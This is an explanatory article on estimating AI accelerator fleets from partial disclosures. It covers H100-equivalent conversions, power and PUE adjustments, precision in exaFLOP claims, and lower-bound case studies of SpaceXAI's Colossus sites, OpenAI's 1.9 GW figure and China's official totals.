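# Estimating total AI accelerator compute from partial public disclosures

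## What is being counted, and what companies disclose

Estimating total AI accelerator compute means using the scattered figures that companies publish to infer how much AI computing power a company, a country or the world has. An accelerator is a chip specialized for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), a Google tensor processing unit (TPU) or an Amazon Trainium. A cluster is a group of accelerators networked to work on one job. A site is one data center campus, which may hold one or more clusters. A fleet is all the accelerators that a company, a country or the world has on a given date.

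Sites and clusters don't have precise boundaries. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of AI compute, treats buildings as one site if they are, as a rule of thumb, within 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them. A cluster can also span several sites. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called the Colossus 1 site in Memphis the largest single cluster then fully running, but excluded Google from the comparison because Google trains models across several data centers at once.

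Governments, researchers and forecasters want fleet totals because compute limits which models a developer can train and how many people it can serve. Some policies also depend on these totals. The US will license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China only if it is shown that the sales will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes testing that condition against the global supply. Epoch AI finds that chip makers do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods, though Nvidia discloses the most. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its own capacity over time, and it reported that capacity in units of electrical power. Lists of sites are also incomplete. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its own list held 46% of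 the world's running AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### Four choices before any arithmetic

An estimator has to settle whose compute to count, which chips, at what date, and in what state.

Chips can be counted by owner or by user, the company that runs its work on them, often by renting. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, as the owner of that site's chips, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as their only user under a May 2026 deal. All of the site's chips therefore appear under SpaceXAI in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users, so adding figures from the two tables may count the same chips twice. A count by user must also either include or exclude the compute that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to serve Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip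 Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by around 10–25%. Chips can be assigned to countries by the location of the company's headquarters or of the chips themselves. Epoch AI uses headquarters for its "China" category and counts smuggled chips in a separate category.

**Which chips.** A raw count adds unlike things. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit speed:

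H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A fleet's total is the sum of this figure over its chip types. At these data-sheet speeds, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e, and a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal about 0.66 million. The unit measures only rated speed, so it excludes the effects of memory, networking and idle time.

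A compute total depends on the date it refers to. A fleet that triples in a year grows by about 32% a quarter, so a figure three months old is already about 24% too low. Single sites can grow faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's second Memphis site at 278,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026 and 1,112,000 in June.

A count of chips may cover those ordered, those sold, or those operational, meaning installed and available for use. Makers such as Nvidia book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers rather than the one that will run them. The time between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center is called the deployment lag. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, once disclosed that installation alone took about three months, and had cut that to weeks by late 2025. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of between half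 a quarter and two quarters, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking.

A company's chip count can vary widely depending on these choices, as an invented company, Larkspur, illustrates. By 31 December 2025, Larkspur has taken delivery of 400,000 chips, each equivalent to one H100, and has ordered 300,000 more. Of the delivered chips, 300,000 are running, of which 240,000 are Nvidia's and 60,000 are Larkspur's own design. Larkspur rents 200,000 of the running chips to customers. Its own AI lab uses the other 100,000 and rents 20,000 more from other companies. A year earlier, Larkspur had 100,000 chips running.

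| What someone counts | Larkspur's total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Owned or on order | 700,000 |
| Owned | 400,000 |
| Owned and running | 300,000 |
| Owned and running, Nvidia chips only | 240,000 |
| Available to its own AI lab | 120,000 |
| Owned and running, a year earlier | 100,000 |

A journalist could report any of these figures as "Larkspur's compute". The figures for real companies differ in the same way. Epoch AI's best guesses for the end of 2025 are that Google owned 5.0 million H100e, had 3.4 million running and allocated 1.6 million to its AI lab, DeepMind.

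### Power as a stand-in for chips

Many companies disclose electrical power instead of chip counts. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators usually quote PUE as an average over time, but estimating capacity requires the ratio at peak. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

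Facility power and IT power figures for the same site can seem to contradict each other. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of facility power per building. That comes to nearly 1.2 GW for eight buildings, the site's target capacity according to The Information. Epoch AI also lists Abilene at 824 MW of IT power.

Some companies use their own measures. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the 2026 prospectus for its sale of shares, defines "Nameplate Compute Draw" as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their all-in power draw, excluding cooling and distribution losses. Epoch AI reads SpaceX's megawatts as server power, which covers even less than IT power, so it converts the company's 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2 to 239 MW. All of these figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

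### Bounds, intervals and best guesses

A strict bound is a value that the total cannot fall below, or cannot exceed, if the stated assumptions hold. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. A best guess is a single number, usually the median of the estimator's probability distribution.

Epoch AI gives a floor, a median and a 90% interval for SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. The floor is 554,000 H100e, the sum of Colossus 1 and the first cluster at Colossus 2, and it holds if SpaceX described those clusters correctly and they were running by then. Epoch AI then allows for rented capacity and for the chance that another cluster was partly live, draws many random combinations of its assumptions, and gets a median of 635,000 with a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The interval starts above the floor because it is a weaker claim: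 by Epoch AI's estimate, there is a 5% chance that the true total is below 587,000. Epoch AI's September announcement had given 551,000 to 700,000 for the same lab and date. An interval changes whenever the estimator's beliefs change, but a floor should change only when one of the facts it rests on turns out to be wrong or someone finds another cluster.

### What each kind of disclosure can support

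The kinds of disclosure below are ordered from strongest to weakest as evidence of what is running now. The order is a rough judgment, and a different question would change it.

Securities filings are the most reliable disclosures because a company that misstates a material fact in one risks lawsuits and penalties. SpaceX's filing gave chip types, chip counts and megawatts for individual clusters, which is enough to estimate a minimum for its total compute. But auditors check the financial statements, not operating measures such as Nameplate Compute Draw, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to look large. SpaceX reported a Nameplate Compute Draw of 1.0 GW for 31 March 2026, while Epoch AI estimated that the two Colossus sites had about 830 MW of IT power running in early April. The difference may come from chips that were installed but idle, or from an error in either figure.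 Companies also choose what to leave out. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which was later removed.

Executives face much the same legal risk on earnings calls, but they tend to speak in rounded shares. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, without specifying whether that meant half of the chips, power or dollars. Estimators can use such a share to divide a total they already have, but they can't derive the total from it. These remarks may be biased in either direction, since managers want investors to see both strong demand and restrained spending.

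Companies can't slant satellite images, but analysts need a model to interpret them. Analysts at Epoch AI count cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate IT power. They believe 80% of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In September 2025 they counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX later reported 210 MW for the cluster there. They also estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside to count. Satellite images also don't show who rents the chips or when the racks start running. By default, Epoch AI dates first operation to 150 days after the roof is complete, and later if cooling or power is still missing.

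Company announcements are most reliable when they describe what a company has now, because customers and partners can contradict them. Companies have reason to exaggerate their future plans, both to impress investors and to discourage rivals.

Permits are better evidence of what a developer plans than of what is running. An air permit gives the number and size of generators, and developers often size backup generators for a site's full load, though less reliably at the largest sites. In March 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator permitted 41 permanent turbines, roughly 1.2 GW, for the plant that powers Colossus 2. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that SpaceXAI had installed none of them by mid-May; satellite images showed an estimated 59 other turbines, mobile or semi-permanent, with about 1.3 GW. The permitted capacity was therefore close to the capacity on site, even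 though the permitted turbines had not been installed. Applicants have reason to request extra capacity so they can expand later, but also to request less where a higher figure would bring stricter review.

Even a leaked memo is written for an audience. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026, with both companies moving toward stock market listings, OpenAI sent its investors a memo that put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, gives the subject line as "Compute is the ballgame." OpenAI knows its own capacity but had reason to round it up. It also had reason to understate Anthropic's, so the 1.4 GW figure is better evidence that Anthropic had a lot of capacity than that it had no more than 1.4 GW. The figure is still an outsider's guess, and Epoch AI allows for anything between 1.0 and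 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

Executives' posts come last. In January 2026, Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, as Teslarati reported. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power that month, and Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. The site passed 900 MW in June. Epoch AI has used Musk's posts to help date clusters when other evidence agreed, so such posts are worth collecting as leads, but a minimum estimate should not be based on one.

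### Planned, contracted and running capacity

The most common way to overstate a fleet is to count capacity that does not exist yet. Running capacity is installed and available, contracted capacity is covered by a signed agreement, and planned capacity is only intended. One announcement may include several of these. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had secured up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon, that nearly 1 GW would come online by the end of the year, and that it was already using over one million Trainium2 chips. Only those chips were running capacity, and at Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts of IT power per chip, a million of them draw about 0.87 GW, roughly a sixth of the announced 5 GW. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) interpreted the deal as a signal that Anthropic was ready to spend heavily, and the 5 GW figure is a stronger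 signal of that than the chip count.

Announced plans can stall. The Decoder reports that OpenAI launched Stargate UK in September 2025 and had put it on hold by the following April, citing regulation and energy costs. Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke of as many as 20 buildings at the Abilene site when the Texas grid operator could supply power for eight. Other plans are completed quickly. SpaceX told investors that it expected to add at least 220,000 chips in the next phase of Colossus 2, while cautioning that such statements are not assurances. Epoch AI estimates that this phase was running by mid-June. Since nobody can tell on the day of an announcement which plans will stall, planned and contracted capacity should be included in forecasts but excluded from any lower bound on the current fleet.

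After defining the quantity and sorting the disclosures, the estimator converts every figure into H100e and adds up the clusters known to be running. This sum is a lower bound, and it comes first because it needs the fewest assumptions. Claims to have the largest cluster may then narrow the range, and extrapolating from partial lists or old figures gives a first guess at the total. Chip sales and production set an upper bound, and spending provides a check that does not depend on counting chips or megawatts. It makes sense to combine the evidence into one range only after these steps, and then to test that range against information released later.

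## Converting reported figures into one unit

Chip counts, power figures and speeds in exaFLOPs each convert to H100 equivalents (H100e) by a different formula. In each conversion, a common mistake can double or halve the result.

### Chip counts

The H100e formula above converts chip counts, using 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) as the H100's speed. For example, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 has about 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), which count as 1.00 H100e each, and 30,000 from the newer Blackwell generation, which count as 2.53 each. The total is 200,000 + 75,900, or about 276,000 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's total for the site.

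Nvidia's data sheets usually quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications. This doubles the H100's quoted speed to 3,958 teraFLOP/s, but it works only if the developer has set half of the model's weights to zero in a regular pattern. Epoch AI halves such figures because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. An estimator who divides a new chip's speed with sparsity by the H100's speed without it, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, will get twice the fleet's real capacity.

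Product names can also be ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, or 126,500 H100e. The total would be 253,000 H100e if it meant superchips and 9.1 million if it meant servers. The server reading is easy to rule out because 9.1 million H100e is nearly twice what Google owned at the end of 2025. The other two are both plausible for a large site, and choosing between them requires a second source, such as a power figure. From here on, "a GB200" means one GPU.

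When an announcement gives a number of chips but no type, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. It assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site that opened in early 2026. Depending on the type, 100,000 Nvidia chips could equal 100,000 H100e or 253,000 H100e.

Definitions of H100e vary. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses "total processing performance", a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits, because its speed doubles when the precision halves. Dean's definition agrees with Epoch AI's for chips that follow the same pattern, but a chip that ran at 500 teraFLOP/s at both precisions would be worth 0.51 H100e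 by Dean's definition and 0.25 by Epoch AI's. Dean also excluded chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100, so an old fleet could have a lower total under his definition even if some of its chips counted for more.

### Power

Power converts through the chips that draw it:

C = P × Σ (sᵢ × eᵢ ÷ wᵢ)

C is the capacity in H100e and P is the IT power in watts. For each chip type i, sᵢ is its share of the power, eᵢ is the H100e of one chip, and wᵢ is the IT power per chip in watts. A chip type's share of the power can differ from its share of the chip count. In an Epoch AI example, a company adds equal numbers of two chips, one drawing 1,500 W and the other 1,000 W, so the split is 50/50 by count but 60/40 by power.

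A data center needs much more power per chip than the chip's own rating. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W, but a standard server with eight of them also has processors, memory and fans, which bring the draw to 1,275 W per GPU. Epoch AI then adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, based on expert advice and a reference design, for a total of about 1,453 W per GPU. Dividing a site's power by 700 W therefore gives about twice as many H100s as the site could run.

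| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip (W) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (predecessor of the H100) | 0.32 | 926 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1.00 | 1,453 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 | 750 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2,216 | 1,140 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,210 |

The Trainium2 wattage is the least certain in the table, because Amazon has not published specifications. Epoch AI estimates a fleet average of about 1,010 H100e per megawatt for Google's TPUs from the fifth generation on.

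SpaceX disclosed both the number of chips and the power of one cluster, which allows a rough check on the GB200 row. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB200s. At 1,833 W of server power each, these would draw 202 MW, and SpaceX reported 210 MW. The two figures are close enough to trust the wattage to within several percent, at least for that design.

### OpenAI's 1.9 GW

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put the company's compute at "~1.9 GW in 2025" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The post doesn't specify the chip types, whether the figure refers to IT or facility power, or whether it is a year-end level or an average over the year. Epoch AI treats it as a year-end figure. That seems right, since Friar compares it with annual recurring revenue, which is also a snapshot.

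Suppose first that the figure is IT power. If every chip were an H100, OpenAI would have had 1.9 billion W ÷ 1,453 W, or about 1.3 million H100e. If every chip were a GB200, it would have had about 909,000 chips, worth 2.3 million H100e. These are not strict bounds, because any A100s in the fleet would reduce the lower figure. Between the two cases, every ten percentage points of power shifted from H100s to GB200s add about 100,000 H100e.

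To choose a point in this range, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's worldwide sales that year, excluding the versions made for China. OpenAI mostly rented Nvidia chips in this period, reportedly on long contracts, so the chips it added in one year should still have been in its fleet the next. The timing of the growth matters because OpenAI added about 1.3 of its 1.9 GW during 2025, just as Nvidia's customers were moving from Hopper to Blackwell.

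The model's end-2025 fleet has about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. Since a Blackwell chip draws more, that is close to an even split by power:

1,900 MW × (0.51 × 688 + 0.49 × 1,211) ≈ 1.8 million H100e

This shortcut leaves out the A100s and treats every Blackwell chip as a GB200. The full model keeps the chip types separate and repeatedly draws random values for its uncertain inputs. Epoch AI used it to produce its published median of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

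Five inputs vary in the model. The last column below shows roughly how far each would move the total if the others stayed put.

| Uncertain input | 90% range | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the disclosed 1.9 GW | −34 to +34 MW | −2% to +2% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 0.90 to 1.20 times the disclosed power | −10% to +20% |
| IT or facility power | 0.73 to 1.05 times the disclosed power | −27% to +5% |
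| Deployment lag | 2 quarters to 0.5 quarters | −17% to +16% |
| IT equipment outside the AI servers | 35% to 0% on top of server power | −16% to +14% |

The lag determines which generation of chips OpenAI was installing in 2025. With a lag of two quarters, more of the year's additions are Hoppers, which deliver less compute per megawatt. There is some reason to assume a long lag for early 2025, because overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, but customers may have caught up by December.

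The model holds the server power of each chip fixed. More importantly, it doesn't account for the possibility that OpenAI's purchases differed from those of Nvidia's average customer. OpenAI might have used its bargaining power to get Blackwells early. But Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its models on premium hardware and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper infrastructure, which may mean older chips. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

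Epoch AI also assumes that chips from other makers were negligible in OpenAI's fleet in 2025. The same assumption won't work for much longer. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, August 2026) lists AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom and Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers, and presents results for OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño. A conversion for the end of 2026 will need terms for more chips, including some whose power draw outsiders don't know.

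### If the figure is facility power

Whether the 1.9 GW refers to IT power or facility power is a yes-or-no question, unlike the other inputs. If the figure included cooling and other overhead, the IT power was 1.9 GW divided by PUE, and the whole estimate shrinks in proportion. OpenAI may instead have counted only the power its servers drew, as SpaceX did, in which case the estimate grows.

| What the 1.9 GW measures | All H100 | Even split by power | All GB200 |
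|---|---|---|---|
| Server power only | 1.49 million | 2.05 million | 2.62 million |
| IT power | 1.31 million | 1.80 million | 2.30 million |
| Facility power, PUE 1.1 | 1.19 million | 1.63 million | 2.09 million |
| Facility power, PUE 1.4 | 0.93 million | 1.28 million | 1.64 million |
| Facility power, PUE 1.7 | 0.77 million | 1.06 million | 1.35 million |

Epoch AI uses the range of 1.1 to 1.7, which is wide at both ends. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, which few operators can match, and the Uptime Institute reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's default peak ratio for such companies is 1.2 or 1.4, so the facility reading would put OpenAI at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million H100e for an even split.

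Epoch AI gives the facility reading a 10% chance because technology companies more commonly quote IT power, and because that reading would leave OpenAI with "just over 1 million" H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the median of 1.74 million falls to about 1 million only at a PUE of 1.7, the top of the range. At the middle of the range, about 1.37, it falls to 1.27 million, which is low but not absurd. Stargate Abilene, the best-known campus serving OpenAI, is some evidence against the first reason, because its reported 1.2 GW target matched facility power, not IT power. An estimate of 1.64 million from OpenAI's cloud spending supports the IT reading. IT power is still the better guess, but a 20% or 30% chance of facility power would be as defensible as 10%.

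Learning whether OpenAI meant facility power or IT power should shift the whole interval. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant facility power, the best guess would drop to around 1.3 million, almost the bottom of the current interval. If it confirmed IT power, most of the interval's long lower tail would disappear.

The same choice arises for countries. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), a report on a Chinese computing conference, gives an average PUE of 1.42 for the country's computing centers in mid-2025. China's plan for its communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), lists 1.25 for newly built large centers. At these ratios, a gigawatt of facility power would be about 700 MW of IT power at a typical Chinese site and 800 MW at a new one. Most AI chips are presumably in the newer buildings. Both figures are operating averages, so PUE at peak is likely a little higher.

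### ExaFLOP claims

Governments and supercomputing centers often report speed. One exaFLOP per second (1 EFLOPS) is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. Dividing the reported speed by the speed of one H100 gives the equivalent number of H100s. Both speeds have to be for operations with the same number of bits, because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. They also have to match on whether they assume sparsity, and on whether they are peak speeds from a data sheet or speeds achieved on real work.

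| What "1 EFLOPS" means | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 8-bit peak, with sparsity | 253 |
| 8-bit peak, no sparsity | 505 |
| 16-bit peak, no sparsity | 1,011 |
| 16-bit, achieved at 40% of peak | 2,527 |
| 64-bit peak | about 15,000 |

The 40% is Dean's assumption for training runs, in which chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The figure in the last row differs so much from the others because traditional supercomputing for physics and weather uses 64-bit numbers.

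Reports of China's official computing total differ on whether they include a precision. At a State Council press conference on July 20, 2026, Xie Cun of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put the country's "intelligent" (AI) computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier. Xie's answer, as printed in China Electronics News, does not include a precision, and neither does CCTV News' English account, *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). The report by Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, adds the label "FP16", for 16-bit numbers.

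The figures for the end of 2025 support that label. The industry plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, lists 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 and a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, again without stating the precision in the table or its notes. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) reports that China's National Data Administration published the same 2025 total, as 1.59 million petaFLOPS, and labeled it FP16. Since both bodies evidently used the same number, the ministry's series is almost certainly in 16-bit operations.

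At 16 bits, 2,185 EFLOPS is about 2.2 million H100e. A reader who assumed 8 bits would get 1.1 million. The higher figure is approximate because it assumes that Chinese chips, like the H100, double their speed at 8 bits, and that the ministry did not add up data-sheet speeds with sparsity. If it did, correcting for that would halve the estimate again. Official bodies also disagree on the total. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million petaFLOPS for the same date, 10% more than the ministry.

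The choice of numerical precision matters even more when comparing totals. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 is about 3,440 EFLOPS at 8 bits, more than twice the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute for all of China. At 16 bits, OpenAI's fleet comes to about 1,720 EFLOPS, which is 8% more than China's total. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

Another comparison had a much larger error. In April 2026 the ministry reported 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March, which the World Internet Conference (2026) also labels FP16. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared this with China's machines on the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by measured speed at 64 bits. As the article acknowledges, the two are not directly comparable, and on the Top500's standard the Chinese total would fall to roughly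 120 to 230 EFLOPS. (Applying the ratio of the H100's 64-bit peak to its 16-bit peak gives 127 EFLOPS.) That reduces the multiple from 6,000 to around 400 to 700.

Most of the remaining difference is probably due to coverage. The ministry counts AI capacity across the country, while the Top500 lists only supercomputers submitted to it, and Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their most advanced ones. A supercomputer list can also include machines without accelerators, such as LineShine, a system in Shenzhen that Dongarra (2026) describes as CPU-only.

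China's figures aren't always comparable with each other, either, because older official totals added general-purpose computing to AI computing. A white paper translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gave a combined total of 135 EFLOPS for 2020. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it for AI. The country seemed to be on course at the end of 2024, with 280 EFLOPS in total and 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

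One quarter later, the ministry's figure for AI alone was 748 EFLOPS. The Digital China Summit (2025) described this as 35% of the national total, which implies a total of about 2,100 EFLOPS, up from 280 three months before. China did not add seven times its existing AI capacity in one quarter, so the ministry had almost certainly changed its definition, perhaps by switching to a lower precision. Within the newer series, the total grew 2.8-fold in a year, from the 788 EFLOPS that Huanqiu reported for June 2025 to 2,185 in mid-2026. Comparing the 2,185 with the 90 EFLOPS of late 2024 would mix the two series and give 24-fold growth in 18 months.

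### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures peak arithmetic, which is not the bottleneck for many uses. Chips have to read a model's weights from memory to generate each piece of text, so how fast a fleet can serve users often depends on memory bandwidth. Dean used processing performance for most of the forecast but used memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model a company could run.

Customers pay more to rent chips with improvements that H100e doesn't count. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and both count as 1.00 H100e. Epoch AI cites August 2025 survey prices from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $1.60 for an H200. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but rented for 20% more. In the table above, the GB300 even looks worse per megawatt than the GB200, because Nvidia put the improvement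 into memory and 4-bit speed.

Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use it, but it notes that inference is more likely to use a 4-bit format. A GB200 runs about twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode, so a GB200 is worth about five H100s for 4-bit inference by peak speed. Moving a fleet from Hopper to Blackwell can therefore increase its capacity to serve users by a larger factor than it increases its H100e.

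H100e also leaves out networking. A hundred thousand H100s count the same whether they are in one cluster or spread across a thousand server rooms, although only the cluster could train a frontier model efficiently. Within a site, the NVL72 server connects 72 GPUs closely enough for them to work almost as one, compared with eight in the standard H100 server. OpenAI says it developed Jalapeño together with its memory, network and software, and Friar reported that the chip beat the commercial systems in a public benchmark on throughput per kilowatt and on latency. A rating in 8-bit operations would not have predicted that result. H100e will become a less accurate measure of developers' fleets as they add more chips built only for inference.

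Utilization falls below 100% because chips can sit idle for lack of work and because working chips rarely reach their peak speed. Epoch AI counts the capacity available to a developer and does not model either effect. At the 40% of peak that Dean assumes, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would do the work of about 700,000 H100s at full rated speed. CCTV News gives a "rack utilization rate" of 71.4% for China's computing facilities, but in Chinese data center statistics that phrase normally means the share of racks that hold equipment, not how busy the chips are.

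Fleets probably run at different fractions of their peak, so comparisons between them need to account for utilization. If two developers each had a million H100e, and one ran at 30% of peak and the other at 45%, the second would get 50% more training done.

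## The lower bound: adding up clusters known to be running

The safest estimate of a fleet is the sum of the clusters that were demonstrably running on the chosen date. An estimator can build it in five steps:

1. List the sites that may belong to the fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a directory that covered 75 sites in August 2026, is a starting point for the largest ones.
2. Keep only the capacity that evidence places in operation by the chosen date. A half-built hall, a signed contract or a cluster that may have started by then counts as zero.
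3. Take the low end of each remaining figure. "Over 220,000 GPUs" becomes 220,000, and "approximately 110,000" becomes 105,000 if the company seems to round to the nearest ten thousand.
4. Remove overlaps, such as chips that one company owns and another rents.
5. Convert everything to H100e and add.

The sum is a valid lower bound if the disclosures about each cluster are accurate, each cluster was still running on the chosen date, the conversion to H100e doesn't overstate any chip's compute, and every chip counted belongs to the fleet as the estimator defined it, by ownership or by use. The list of sites doesn't need to be complete, because omitting a site makes the bound looser but still valid.

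### SpaceXAI at the end of 2025

This method works well for SpaceXAI, then called xAI, because the lab kept nearly all its chips at two sites. Colossus 1 had 230,000 chips (276,000 H100e), and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s (278,000 H100e). Together they give a lower bound of 554,000 H100e, or 87% of the 635,000 that Epoch AI estimates the lab used in total.

Most of the difference is rented capacity, which Epoch AI puts at 30,000 to 120,000 H100e. xAI trained its Grok 2 model in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and it may well have kept them, since large cloud contracts often run for several years. Nobody has confirmed that it did, so the floor excludes them. Including them would have raised the floor by less than 4%. The rest of the difference comes from a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second cluster was running by 31 December.

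Applying the five steps strictly gives less than 554,000. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, it announced "over 220,000" GPUs, about 10,000 fewer than the total from xAI's own figures. If the missing chips were Blackwells, the site had 25,000 fewer H100e.

A bigger problem is that part of Colossus 1 went offline in the autumn. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity fell from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, when xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and a new substation was not yet connected. Epoch AI returns its estimate to 276,000 on 7 November because the substation was due to start in the autumn. That expectation dates from May, when the Memphis utility expected to supply another 150 MW that autumn, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The first image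 in Epoch AI's timeline that shows the substation connected is from February 2026.

| Evidence accepted | Colossus 1 (H100e) | Colossus 2 (H100e) | Sum | Share of 635,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's floor | 276,000 | 278,000 | 554,000 | 87% |
| Low ends of the chip counts | 251,000 | 266,000 | 517,000 | 81% |
| State of the sites in the October 2025 images | 209,000 | 278,000 | 487,000 | 77% |

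Colossus 1 was probably back at full capacity by New Year. That likelihood is enough for a best guess but not for a defensible lower bound, which is 487,000.

### Dating each phase

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus discussed above, is the best source for what is inside the Colossus sites but a poor one for when the hardware started running. SpaceX wrote that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days and the second, with 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW, in 64 days, but it gave no calendar dates for either. The prospectus therefore shows only that both were running by 1 June 2026, when SpaceX filed it. The second cluster started before Christmas if the 64 days began when the first cluster started in mid-October, or in early April if they began in early February.

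Satellite images narrow this down. In an image from 8 September 2025, Epoch AI saw gas turbines that were not yet fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked connected and the battery facility looked complete. Epoch AI matched this stage of construction to the first cluster in the filing, which was consistent with Musk's posts from the time. A new array of large cooling fans was almost complete on 13 January 2026 and operating by 6 April. Epoch AI therefore places the start of the second cluster between January and April, but notes that some of its chips may have started earlier.

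The analysts needed the filing because they would otherwise have had to guess the number and type of chips from the cooling. They also needed the images, without which they might have included a second cluster in the lower bound for December even though it was most likely not running.

Relying on executives' statements would have distorted the lower bound far more. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk's gigawatt claim in January was based on 550,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips would equal about 1.4 million H100e, and adding them to Colossus 1 would have tripled the lower bound. Musk also expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*, but Epoch AI estimates 490 MW of IT power for that month.

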